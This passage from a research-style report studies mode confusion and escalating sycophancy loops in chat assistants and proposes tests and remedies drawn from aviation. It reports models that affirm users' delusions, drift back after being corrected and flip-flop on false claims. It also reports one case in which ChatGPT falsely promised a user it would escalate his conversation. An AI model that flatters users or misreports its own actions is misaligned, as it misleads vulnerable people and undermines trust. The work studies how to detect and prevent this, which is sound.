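1. Describe the real system as a state machine, which is a list of states and rules for moving between them. Rushby needed only the autopilot's vertical mode and whether the capture was armed. He left out speeds and exact altitudes.
2. Describe what the user believes as a second, simpler state machine. A pilot might reasonably think that the capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft arrives or somebody switches it off.
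3. Define what it means for the two to agree. Here, the pilot should believe that the capture is on exactly when the real system is either armed or levelling off.
4. Have a program feed the same events to both machines in every possible order, checking for agreement as it goes.
5. If they disagree, print the sequence of events that led there.

The program took 0.24 seconds to find the captain's problem: arm the capture, approach the altitude, select a rate of climb.

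The program also found faults in the repairs. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand and proposed a fix. When Rushby put the fix into his model, the program found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed the capture without the pilot expecting it. He corrected that, and the program found that pressing the capture button twice caused another problem. After one more change, the two machines matched in all seven states the system could reach.

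Rushby then simulated a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip at any time, which caused many disagreements. Next he added a light that showed when the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before each action. The pilot could then predict the result of every action, but only with the last design change still in place, because the light did not fix the confusing button.

The method depends on someone choosing a plausible mental model, and it can't show whether a busy pilot would look at the light. It is a way of finding surprises, but some may remain even when it finds none.

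### The founder's conversation as two state machines

A simplified version of the founder's conversation is small enough to search by hand. Suppose her assistant has three states. As a critic, it judges the plan. As a drafter, it writes what she asks for but still gives an honest opinion on request. As a co-author, it defends the plan no matter what she asks.

The user can make three kinds of request. A request for writing switches the assistant from critic mode to drafter mode, or from drafter mode to co-author mode. A question such as "Is £40 too much?" switches it from drafter mode back to critic mode, but doesn't switch it out of co-author mode. An explicit request for weak points always returns it to critic mode.

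Her mental model has only two states. She thinks the assistant writes when she asks for writing and judges when she asks for a judgement or weak points. The two machines agree as long as she believes she is talking to a critic whenever she is, and only then. The table gives the assistant's real state first and her belief second.

| Before the request | After a request for writing | After a request for a judgement | After a request for weak points |
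|---|---|---|---|
| Critic / critic | Drafter / writer | Critic / critic | Critic / critic |
| Drafter / writer | Co-author / writer | Critic / critic | Critic / critic |
| Co-author / writer | Co-author / writer | **Co-author / critic** | Critic / critic |

Starting from the top row, no sequence of one or two requests causes a disagreement. Of the 27 sequences of three, exactly one does: writing, writing, judgement. She asks for help wording the offer, then for a name, then whether £40 is too much. The investor page came later in her real conversation, but the disagreement could have started without it.

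The table also shows how far a label would help her. Suppose the screen says "co-author" just before she asks about the price. She reads the label correctly but still expects her question to switch the assistant back to critic mode, so she misreads the answer. She also needs to know what would change the mode, or to see the label again on the reply.

A developer could instead make the assistant switch back to critic mode whenever a user asks for a judgement. The bold entry would then become "critic / critic", and the search would find no disagreement. But another user, polishing an investor page, might ask "Is £40 too much?" to get help defending the price. The switch to critic mode would surprise that user, and a search using their mental model would find the disagreement.

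### A formal definition, and a way to avoid surprise by knowing nothing

*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) defines a mode as a potential future behaviour, meaning everything safety-relevant that the system may do or refuse to do from then on. This definition suits assistants because users can't see a model's internal state and care only about what it will do next.

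In their notation, a trace is a sequence of events, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. Let *P* be the system as the user perceives it and *U* the user's mental model, both reduced to what matters for safety. There is no mode confusion if:

traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*U*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*U*)

Mode confusion occurs whenever the system does something the user thought impossible or refuses something the user thought certain. For example, the founder is certain that a question about the price will get a judgement, but the co-author doesn't give one.

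Under the definition, users can become confused because they fail to perceive what the system is doing, have wrong beliefs about how it works, or ignore something that matters when they simplify. An indicator helps with the first cause, while the second needs a better explanation or a simpler design. In the table, the founder's main problem is a wrong belief, so the label before her question doesn't help.

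A user who expects several behaviours won't be surprised by any of them. If the founder believed that every answer might be either a judgement or a sales pitch, she would never be confused under this definition, but she would also learn nothing from the answers. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that it is hard in practice to keep track of a growing number of possibilities. The larger problem for a test of awareness is that a completely uncertain user would pass it.

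### What breaks when behaviour is probabilistic and learned

The table works because its rules are invented. Nobody has a complete list of a real assistant's learned modes, and there is no short list of events because a user can type anything. The assistant may act as a critic on one run of a conversation and as a co-author on the next run of the same conversation. A new version of the model can change the odds of every mode.

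Even a little unpredictability causes trouble in conventional systems. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton searched the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or following distance. They found 116 places where the standard broke one of four rules that support mode awareness, and judged 62 of them potentially dangerous in simulated driving.

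In 46 of the 116, the same mode, conditions and driver input could lead to different next modes. For example, the standard doesn't specify which active mode the car enters when it leaves standby. Even a driver who knew the standard perfectly couldn't predict the next mode, and Byrnes and Sturton doubt that any interface could make such a system usable.

Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for a chat assistant, because the founder can read a label on a reply before she acts on it, while a driver may have only a second or two to react. Still, adding a sentence to the standard can remove an ambiguity, and a language model's developer has no equivalent fix.

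Testers can replace the fixed rules with measured frequencies. They could copy the founder's conversation after two requests for writing, ask each copy about the £40 price and count how many defend it. If 80 out of 100 do, a user who expects a judgement will be wrong about 80% of the time. This method requires far more computing than Rushby's search and can cover only a sample of conversations.

### Asking users to predict the next reply

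The comparison also requires knowing what the user expects, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Asking people whether they noticed an indicator isn't enough. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of people who were shown no AI label reported seeing one.

A better test would pause a conversation after the user asks a question and before the reply appears. The user would estimate the chances of each kind of reply, such as an objection to the price or a defence of it. The testers would run many copies of the conversation to find how often each kind actually occurs.

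The estimates need a score that rewards accuracy and penalizes misplaced confidence. One suitable measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated chances and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose the assistant really defends the price 80% of the time.

| User's estimate | If the reply defends the price | If the reply objects | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
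| 90% objection, 10% defence | 1.62 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| 50% each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% objection, 80% defence | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

The first user, the founder, is confident that she is talking to a critic. The second expects anything, so she avoids surprise but scores worse than the third, who knows the probabilities. No user can average better than 0.32 here, because the assistant itself is unpredictable.

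Testers would randomly assign users to see no indicator, a lasting label, a notice when the mode changes, or both the label and the notice. Some conversations should contain no mode change, so that people who always suspect flattery aren't mistaken for people who notice the change. Testers should pause to ask each person about the mode only once, or perhaps a few times far apart, because the question itself prompts people to watch for changes.

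A second question, "What would you type to get an honest objection?", could test whether users know how to change the mode. Testers could then send each suggestion to copies of the conversation and see whether it worked. They could also record how confident people were about the plan before and after reading the reply, to learn whether awareness affects judgement.

### What user studies have found so far

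Karny and colleagues ran a similar test with their live display. The 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated how it had behaved. Everyone first did this without a display. In a second session, some again had no display, some saw a static chart based only on the instructions, and the rest saw the live display.

In the first session, people's ratings after chatting were less accurate than their predictions beforehand. With the ordinary assistant, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second session, people who saw either chart were more accurate than those who saw none by about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen person with a chart would be more accurate than one without roughly 60% of the time. The live chart did better than the static one on the main measure,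 but the difference was not significant on two secondary measures.

By the end of the study, people without a chart also rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale, though their predictions were no more accurate. People with a chart showed no such increase in confidence.

The main weakness is that the researchers graded people against the model's internal trait scores, which the live chart also showed, rather than against its replies. People still had to combine the scores over the whole conversation, but someone could do well by remembering the chart without understanding the chatbot any better.

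One participant ignored the live chart, saying they could judge the replies themselves. They gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating, although its internal score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat this as a large error but acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. This participant might have done well if asked to predict the next reply instead.

The static chart can mislead users because it doesn't keep up with the assistant's behaviour. One person who used the chart to guide their ratings judged the chatbot mildly sycophantic, close to their original prediction, although the internal score had pointed strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns.

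The study can't show whether a lasting indicator works better than a notice, because the live version combined a chart with cues that marked changes. The cues appeared after every message and highlighted the trait that had moved most. If a display shows a "behavioral swing" at every turn, users may learn to ignore it and then miss a swing that matters.

Users' ratings of a display are a poor guide to whether it works. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) studied 80 people who designed their own emotional-support chatbots. They misjudged 11 of 15 traits, expecting more honesty and empathy than the internal scores showed. They rated a chart of the predicted traits 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and it made them trust their chatbot more, but the study found no evidence that it helped them anticipate what the chatbot would do.

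## How can a mode change be undone, or an escalating conversation stopped?

A user can often switch an assistant back to its old setting with one click, but its old behaviour may not return. She may also still believe what it told her before she switched back. The most dependable way to restore the behaviour is to remove the earlier messages from the model's input. The user probably needs evidence from outside the conversation to recover her judgement.

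### Three meanings of "reversible"

"Reversible" can mean that the user can switch the setting back, that the assistant's behaviour returns to what it was, or that the user's beliefs and plans recover. When a pilot puts an autopilot back into altitude hold, it will hold its altitude, whatever it was doing before. A chat assistant may not return to its earlier behaviour when the user switches a setting back, because its replies depend on the whole transcript.

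If Claude's safety checks move a conversation to a less capable model and the user later switches back, the setting changes at once. But the stronger model now reads the weaker model's answers as part of the conversation and may build on a mistake in them. Even if the founder deletes her chat, a note that she is building a bicycle-repair company may remain in memory and affect her next one.

The assistant's behaviour can also recover while the user's belief remains inflated. Suppose the founder opens a new chat and gets a fair critic from the first message. She is still confident, and may have paid a deposit on a van. In the minimal loop, the critic's gain was 0.95, so an excess conviction of 40 points would still be about 24 after ten more turns.

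### Corrections that wear off

A user who notices that an assistant has become too agreeable will probably tell it to stop. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tested how long such a correction lasts. Simulated users put delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. Luthra tried three corrections: telling the model at the fourth turn to "be honest", telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess itself partway through the conversation.

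The models pushed back explicitly after each correction. But once the simulated user returned to the original line, they drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns. When Luthra presented the same claims in isolation, the model criticised them correctly, so it had the knowledge to identify the errors.

Luthra also tested other possible causes. Telling the model how senior the user was made no clear difference, and neither did removing the emotional and existential material, but each of these tests used one model and a small sample. The model was more critical when the claims came from an AI agent than from a person.

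Luthra's best explanation is that the model follows its own earlier validating replies, which outweigh a brief correction, but the experiments did not test this. The explanation fits the Gemma experiment, in which hiding the model's earlier replies removed most of the escalation. Renewed pressure from the simulated user could also cause the drift back by itself. A tester could separate the two explanations by replacing the validating replies with neutral ones before making the correction. Most of the interventions ran only on Haiku 5.5, but Luthra's summary names Haiku 4.5 among the models that drifted back, so it isn't clear which version produced which results.

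The minimal loop shows why even a successful correction might not last. Suppose the founder's excess conviction has reached 40 points, with the assistant as co-author and a gain of 1.10. She tells it to be honest, and it gives her no encouragement for two turns. Her excess falls to 32 and then to about 26. If the assistant then goes back to being a co-author, her excess is back at 40 five turns later, because the correction reduced the excess but left the co-author gain at 1.10.

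A long history doesn't make every model worse, however. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examines how conversation history affects replies to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on. Starting a new chat with one of these safer models removes the earlier flattery, but also the warning signs that made the model more cautious.

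### Where each remedy cuts the loop

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction against agreement | How strongly the assistant endorses the user, at every turn | The earlier replies |
| Fresh conversation | Removes the earlier replies from the model's input | Stored memory, and anything the user pastes back in |
| Editing or branching the history | Removes everything after a chosen message | Any drift before that message |
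| Clearing memory | Stops past conversations from shaping new ones | The current transcript |
| Second model without the history | Adds an opinion that doesn't depend on the transcript | The original conversation |
| Break | Gives the user's conviction time to fade | The transcript she comes back to |
| Ending the chat | Stops this exchange | The user's freedom to open another |
| Handover to a person | Adds someone who can check facts and act | The chatbot, if the user goes back to it |

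Only the last few remedies act on the user directly, while the others change the assistant's side of the feedback loop and leave the user to recover by herself.

### Standing instructions

A standing instruction can lower the feedback loop's gain because it stays in the model's input at every turn, whereas a single rebuke can't lower it for long. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two examples. The mild one asks the model to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to point out gently when something seems wrong. The assertive one tells the model to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree", and not to change an answer because of pushback alone.

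Simple instructions do not work reliably. In *SWAY* (2026), a plain instruction against sycophancy had no effect on some models and made others more sycophantic. Most models showed almost no sycophancy after being given ten worked examples of a five-step line of reasoning.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that when a user held a wrong belief, an instruction against sycophancy modestly reduced how often models abandoned correct answers for incorrect ones, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, the instruction also led DeepSeek to give uncertain answers to 21.8% of the questions it had been answering correctly despite the user's mistake, and Doubao to 20.9%. An assistant that hedges this often is less likely to mislead the founder, but it is also less useful to her.

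An instruction can also ask the model to reflect on its own answers, but this may backfire. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) analysed the written reasoning of models under pressure to endorse false medical claims. In multi-turn conversations, models endorsed the claim less than 2% of the time when little of their reasoning went to revisiting their own answer, and about 77% of the time when more than 40% did. This is a correlation, and a model that is already wavering would naturally write more about its own answer. The models also had the verified answer in their instructions from the start, so reconsidering it could only do harm. Reconsidering could help in a conversation that has already gone wrong.

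The details of what the model has to check seem to matter. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found that asking models to assess the user's distress backfired, but an instruction that dealt specifically with delusions and explained how to respond to them worked. Similarly, "Are you being honest?" is too vague a check for the founder's assistant. "List what a repair shop charges for the same job, then compare it with £40" gives the model something to check against.

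### A rule that every new mode needs a new conversation

The rule that allows one mode per conversation comes from *When the Loop Closes*, which describes what happened to its first author in February 2026. Over about three days, ending with a sleepless night, the author built a set of instructions to make a commercial assistant work as a "second brain". The instructions defined an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a "meta" mode for examining the system itself. A separate file described the author's values, attachments and fears, and strict rules required the assistant to ignore it outside the emotional mode.

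Within 48 hours the author was handing decisions to the assistant. A friend watching over a shared screen noticed that the author had stopped answering him and was typing the friend's words into the assistant instead. The author had asked a second friend for criticism that did not come from an AI, then had the assistant write the reply to it and sent that reply without saying so. The second friend sensed something bot-like in the reply but couldn't tell why.

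According to the paper, the rules about ignoring the file are at fault. A transformer language model gives each earlier piece of text a weight when it produces the next piece, and the formula for these weights never gives exactly zero. Telling the model to ignore the emotional file can therefore reduce the file's influence, but only leaving the file out of the input is guaranteed to remove it.

This is a sound argument against treating instructions as a guarantee, but a weight above zero can still be too small to change an answer. The paper didn't measure the weights or their effect on the replies, and it accepts that models usually follow instructions fairly well. It also can't rule out another cause for the author's behaviour, because the author has bipolar I disorder, which had been in remission for five years, and had just lost a night's sleep.

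The paper reports no similar collapse with the redesigned system, which had the one-mode rule, but this barely tested the redesign. The first productive use the paper documents was help with an email on 11 February. By then the author had slept with the help of medication and grown bored with the old system. The author later dropped the new system too, concluding that no design can protect a person who wants to get round it.

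The rule still makes sense, because earlier messages can't influence a reply if the model never receives them. The Gemma experiment is better evidence for this than the case is.

### Starting again without losing everything

A fresh conversation works only if the user doesn't bring the old one with her. If the founder pastes in her investor page and asks for an opinion, she also pastes in the co-author's praise. She would do better to list, in neutral words, her costs, prices and the number of offices she has spoken to, without saying whose idea it is.

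Branching can save her the retyping. She could return to the message before she asked for a name and ask about the £40 there. The assistant would still have the critic's objections and her answers to them, but none of the promotional copy. She has to know roughly where the conversation went wrong, which is hard when the drift was gradual, but she could try several points and see where the answer changes.

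A more precise option would be to let users choose which earlier material a reply may draw on. *Thinkink* (Payandeh, Vogel and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar tool for drawing and handwriting. Its canvas shows in red the material the model will use for a request, and the user can add a sketch to that material and ask again. A chat version could let the founder untick the investor page. Payandeh and colleagues tried the final tool with only ten people, and they were studying how people develop ideas rather than how models drift.

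A new chat with the same assistant may be enough for the second opinion, since Luthra's model could criticise the same claims when it received them without the conversation. A different model has the further advantage that it may not share the first one's trained habits. Gemini helped Allan Brooks doubt what ChatGPT had told him. But either model has only the user's account, while a friend who knows the user can ask about what she left out.

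Clearing memory can make an assistant less safe for people at risk. OpenAI created safety summaries because some dangers become apparent only across several conversations. A reset that erases everything would also erase the evidence that caution is needed. Developers could store safety records separately from other memory, so that a user can delete notes about her business plan while a short-lived safety record remains, provided that she can see the record and dispute it.

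### Breaks, endings and handovers

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. That same month, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end a chat in rare cases of persistent abuse. If Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic instructed the models not to use this ability when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others.

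Taking a break is like the T-38 pilot letting go of the stick. A user's conviction may fade when she stops typing, but the assistant will not have changed when she comes back, so she should start a new conversation rather than return to the old one.

Some people return to the system before they have recovered. *When the Loop Closes* describes how its author seemed to recover after a long sleep on 7 February but went back the next day without knowing why. The author last used the system on 10 February and reports that it had become boring. The paper concludes that disrupting the reward works better than asking for willpower, which is plausible but rests on one person's experience.

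A handover to a person is the strongest remedy, but also the easiest for a chatbot to fake. Adler documented that ChatGPT falsely promised Brooks it would escalate his conversation. The software around the model should therefore make and confirm the handover, and the model should be unable to announce one by itself. Researchers quoted by Stanford University (2026) suggest filters that detect possible delusional spirals, and clear rules for escalating a crisis when a user shows tendencies towards self-harm or violence. They acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle.

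Models are getting better at recognising an obvious crisis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports that the eight models it evaluated made safety interventions in only about a third of the turns that called for one. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, though they still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and role-play about suicide. The two tests used different measures, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

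### False alarms

Even a good detector would mostly flag people who don't need help, because dangerous conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag almost 10,000, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

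A break reminder triggered by a false alarm does little harm. Ending a chat by mistake may cut someone off from the only support they have that evening, and alerting a stranger by mistake invades the user's privacy. Developers should therefore use mild remedies when the evidence is weak and reserve handovers for strong evidence, such as a stated plan to hurt someone.

The wording of a reply can also show suspicion of the user. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) scores replies to users with signs of psychosis on whether they validate the delusion and whether they call the user delusional or try to diagnose them. Telling a user "you sound scared" does neither. An assistant can therefore stop agreeing without becoming cold, which matters most to someone who has relied on its warmth for weeks. The grief over GPT-4o's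 withdrawal showed how attached people can become to an assistant's manner, although nobody has measured how much harm an abrupt change of tone does.

### When the cure makes an assistant stubborn

An assistant that never changes its mind under pressure would also be a bad critic. If the founder comes back with signed letters from three offices that will pay £40 a month, the assistant should judge the price more favourably, but an instruction to resist pushback might prevent that.

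Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish unsupported yielding, in which a model gives way to pushback that contains no evidence, from rational updating, in which it changes its answer because the user supplied evidence. Suppressing unsupported yielding can also suppress rational updating. They tried to separate the two behaviors by adjusting the model's internal activations, but the gains were modest and depended on the model.

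Longer replies may help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, the two become separate, and pushback leads to more self-correction than caving. A developer who makes an assistant both brief and less sycophantic may therefore also make it less likely to correct itself.

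Some models go past neutral and lean against the user. In *SWAY*, where a score of zero means no lean either way, the worked examples pushed Claude Haiku's score from −0.08 to −0.37 as users expressed more commitment to a claim. This would stop the founder's spiral, but the model would also lean against her when she was confident and right.

An assistant can also switch between accepting and rejecting a claim without any intervention. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study that repeatedly presented seven models with false claims, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the claims in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model, and some alternated unpredictably between affirming and rejecting them. A user who wants to believe a false claim can keep repeating it and stop if the assistant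 agrees.

Remedies also need to be tested again as models change, which happens quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models. By September 2026, six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared in newer models, and so had the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. But praise that follows the user's preference had become stronger. An instruction to stand firm may therefore overcorrect a fault that a new model no longer has, while doing little about the kind of praise that misled the founder.

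### Getting the user's judgement back

Conversation with an AI can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold, not only new ones like those that Costello and colleagues created and then reversed. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* describes an earlier experiment in which three rounds of conversation with an AI reduced people's existing belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The reduction was still there two months later. The conversations may have worked because the AI responded to the evidence that each person had given.

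A chatbot can therefore help to undo a false belief, though these participants had not built theirs with the chatbot that corrected it.

Users may be poor judges of their own recovery. *When the Loop Closes* reports that its author felt recovered at least two days before a friend stopped noticing an AI's turns of phrase in the author's messages. This shows that someone else can see an effect the user has missed, though the effect here was a borrowed style rather than a false belief.

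Plans are harder to reverse than opinions. Starting a new chat won't recover the founder's deposit on the van, so the best time to get an outside opinion is before she spends any money. She could ask ten offices to pay for the first month in advance. If nine refuse, she will have evidence about demand that neither the critic nor the co-author could have given her.

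## How can testers find loops that escalate over many turns?

Testers can find a slow loop by letting a simulated user react to the assistant for dozens of turns, disturbing the conversation slightly, and measuring whether the disturbance grows. Short tests usually miss such loops. Long tests usually miss them too if nothing important changes during the test, as a Navy test team found when it tried to refuel an F-14 in the air.

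### The F-14 and the refuelling basket

The team wanted to know whether the fighter could refuel and land on a ship while flying on a backup control system, which could move the tail surfaces at only 10 degrees a second instead of 35. The testers knew such slow controls might cause an oscillation, so they approached the tanker in stages and checked the handling at each distance. According to an account quoted by the National Research Council, the aircraft earned the best handling grade up to about 5 feet from the basket, the funnel at the end of the tanker's hose.

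They went ahead confidently. The moment the F-14's probe touched the basket, the aircraft began to pitch out of control. The pilot immediately cut the engines to idle and extended the speed brakes, but by the time the probe came free, the F-14 was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees. A chase aircraft 500 feet to the side had to swerve to avoid it.

A similar loss of control on a later test flight showed why the gradual approach had revealed nothing. In the seconds before contact, the pilot's stick inputs tripled in size. Until the last 2 or 3 feet, the pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage, which allowed errors measured in feet. Then the pilot began aiming the probe at the basket, which allowed errors of only inches. The aircraft hadn't changed, but its slow controls couldn't keep up with the new task.

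More stages wouldn't have helped, because every stage tested formation flying. A tester could make the same mistake with the founder's assistant by running thirty relaxed messages about bicycles. The tester wouldn't learn what happens when a dealer is waiting for her deposit on the van and she asks whether to pay it. In the minimal loop, her responsiveness was 0.3 and the critic's gain was 0.95. If the pressure tripled her responsiveness to 0.9, the gain would be 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25, and her excess conviction would double in about three turns, even though the assistant was still a critic.

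### What flight testers now look for

The National Research Council listed lessons from accidents like these. Testers should assume that an aircraft is susceptible until they have shown otherwise. They should use demanding tasks that make pilots respond strongly, and try combinations of modes, failures and pilot actions. They should not leave out an input on the grounds that a pilot would never make it.

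Saab's "klonk method" applies the last rule. The tester pushes the stick as far as it goes in one direction, holds it there, slams it to the opposite stop, and repeats this up to a chosen number of times while also moving the stick from side to side. Nobody flies like that on purpose, but the method exposed the kind of growing delay between stick and control surfaces that had caused the second JAS 39 accident.

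For an assistant, the equivalent is a user who writes "YES!!!" forty times, changes her mind in every message, or pastes each reply back in as proof of the previous one. These inputs are worth testing even if they seem unrealistic, because real users do things few developers would have thought to test. People in the 19 chat logs, for example, invented coded messages to preserve their chatbot's personality.

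Developers should also include testers who have never used the language model, because people who work with it all day probably adapt to it. Test pilots adapt so quickly to an aircraft's faults that they may not notice they are compensating, so the Council recommends paying particular attention to what each pilot says after the first flight. On the Boeing 777, customers' pilots, rather than the company's own, were the first to encounter some of the oscillations.

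The number of mode combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If an assistant has two models, plus memory, web search and a teenage setting that can each be on or off, it has 16 combinations of declared modes and 240 possible changes between them. Learned modes add more. Testers can start with the changes that happen without a command, since users are least likely to notice those.

Standard tasks aren't always enough either. Jones, Alexander and colleagues (2020), in *In-Flight Test Campaign to Validate PIO Detection and Assessment Tools*, report that earlier simulator studies using standard helicopter manoeuvres did not always expose pilot-induced oscillations (PIOs). In their own flights, changing the manoeuvres exposed the oscillations more consistently, although only one pilot made the formal evaluations. Testers probably need to adjust a fixed set of test conversations in the same way,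 until it can detect an assistant that they have deliberately made unstable.

### A test in five parts

These lessons suggest a way to test the founder's assistant.

Software stores the simulated founder's conviction as a number. After each encouraging reply, it raises the number by an amount the tester has set, and a language model writes her next message to match. Because the software stores the number outside the language model, the tester can change how strongly she responds to encouragement without rewriting her personality.

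The tester runs the conversation at several levels of user responsiveness and looks for the lowest one at which enthusiasm grows. The minimal loop becomes unstable when the user's responsiveness multiplied by the assistant's endorsement exceeds 0.2. That puts the responsiveness threshold at 0.4 for the critic, whose endorsement is 0.5, and at 0.2 for the co-author, whose endorsement is 1.0. A user with a responsiveness of 0.3 is therefore safe with the critic but not with the co-author, so a developer learns more from the two thresholds than from a single pass or fail.

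After each reply, the software copies the conversation and adds the £40 question to the copy, as in the test for a learned mode. It scores the answer and deletes the copy, so the question can't influence the real conversation.

Testers should compare each answer with the first as well as with the previous one. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) makes both comparisons for a model that repeatedly rewrites its own output. The meaning stabilized when the model repeatedly paraphrased a text, but kept drifting when it repeatedly negated the text. These loops had no user, but the same comparisons are useful for conversations. In a slow escalation, each answer may look almost the same as the one before, and only the comparison with the first shows how far the assistant has moved.

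The tester plants a disturbance at the fifth message by having the founder add, "I couldn't sleep last night, I'm so excited about this." The sentence contains no information about offices or repair costs, so a fair critic has no reason to change its opinion of the price. The tester also runs the same conversation without the sentence, and repeats both versions many times because the replies vary.

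The difference between the twins is the disturbance. Suppose the assistant's average support for the £40 price is 4 points higher in the disturbed conversations five turns after the sentence, and 11 points higher 25 turns after it. The difference grows by a factor of (11/4)^(1/20), or about 1.05, per turn. Without the twins, the tester couldn't tell this growth from the ordinary rise in support when the founder answers objections well.

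**The tester forces a mode change.** In some runs, the founder makes the requests that turned the critic into a co-author. In others, the tester switches a declared mode, such as the model or memory. The tester then plants a second disturbance and measures its growth separately, because the first measurement applied to a different mode.

The last phase tests recovery. The simulated founder switches to the dull tax questions from the test for a learned mode, and the tester checks whether the assistant's judgement of the price recovers. The tester keeps checking after the founder returns to her original subject, because that is when Luthra's corrections wore off.

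Testers can use the dial as another way to check for hysteresis. They turn up the founder's responsiveness until the conversation starts to escalate, then turn it down until the escalation stops. If it starts at 0.3 but doesn't stop until 0.1, a user who calms down to her usual level somewhere between the two will remain stuck in the loop.

### Is it a loop or only drift?

An assistant can become warmer over 30 turns without a feedback loop. It may drift because the conversation is long, or the simulated user may become more excited regardless of what the assistant says. Soligo and colleagues separated some of these causes for Gemma by changing one part of the conversation at a time, and the same approach works here.

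| Control | What it removes | What continued growth would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the calm twin's user messages after the disturbance | The user's reactions to the assistant | The assistant is amplifying its own earlier replies |
| Give the simulated user neutral replies instead of the assistant's | The assistant's encouragement | The simulated user escalates by herself |
| Have the user write only "Go on" | The user's enthusiasm | The assistant drifts without encouragement |
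| Hide the assistant's earlier answers from it | The assistant's influence on itself | The user's messages are enough to keep the growth going |

The first control needs the calm twin's messages because replaying the disturbed conversation would feed the assistant the excited messages that the loop produced. Its replies would then become warmer even though the user could no longer react.

If the growth disappears both when the user can't react and when the assistant's encouragement is missing, the tester has good evidence of a loop. Sometimes each control removes only part of the growth. The assistant's own momentum and the user's reactions can each be too weak to cause runaway feedback alone but still cause it together.

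### What replaying real conversations can show

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test that uses fixed messages, and comes from some of the researchers who studied the 19 chat logs. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave each model the real transcript up to one of the person's messages, scored its answer and discarded it. For the next message, they went back to the original transcript, so nothing a tested model wrote could affect what the person wrote next.

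Most of the stretches had 20 messages or fewer, partly because the researchers had to remove personal details by hand. In a separate experiment, they added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Part of this rise could come from the model imitating bad examples, such as delusional replies, in the added messages. Moore and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour. Another 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or similarly personal behaviour by about 6, and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4. They had no clear effect on sycophancy.

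Because the user's messages were fixed, the rise can't come from a loop between the user and the tested model. Testers must subtract this kind of drift before claiming to have found a loop. Replay also can't show whether the tested model would have led the person into that situation. A cautious model might have ended the discussion at message ten, but the test makes it answer message 300.

The study also shows that original replies can be a misleading baseline. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the scored replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same transcripts, it did so in 50.3%. They had picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so a second try was likely to look better even if the model hadn't changed. Differences in memory or in the app's instructions may also have contributed.

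GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, which is 71 points below the original replies and 35 points below GPT-4o's second try. The 35-point difference is the fairer estimate of how much better GPT-5.4 is.

### Why short tests miss slow loops

Suppose a planted sentence adds 10 points to the founder's conviction. The table shows how large the addition becomes at three values of the loop gain.

| Gain per turn | After 5 turns | After 20 turns | After 30 turns |
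|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7 points | 3.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 1.02 | 11.0 points | 14.9 points | 18.1 points |
| 1.10 | 16.1 points | 67.3 points | 174 points |

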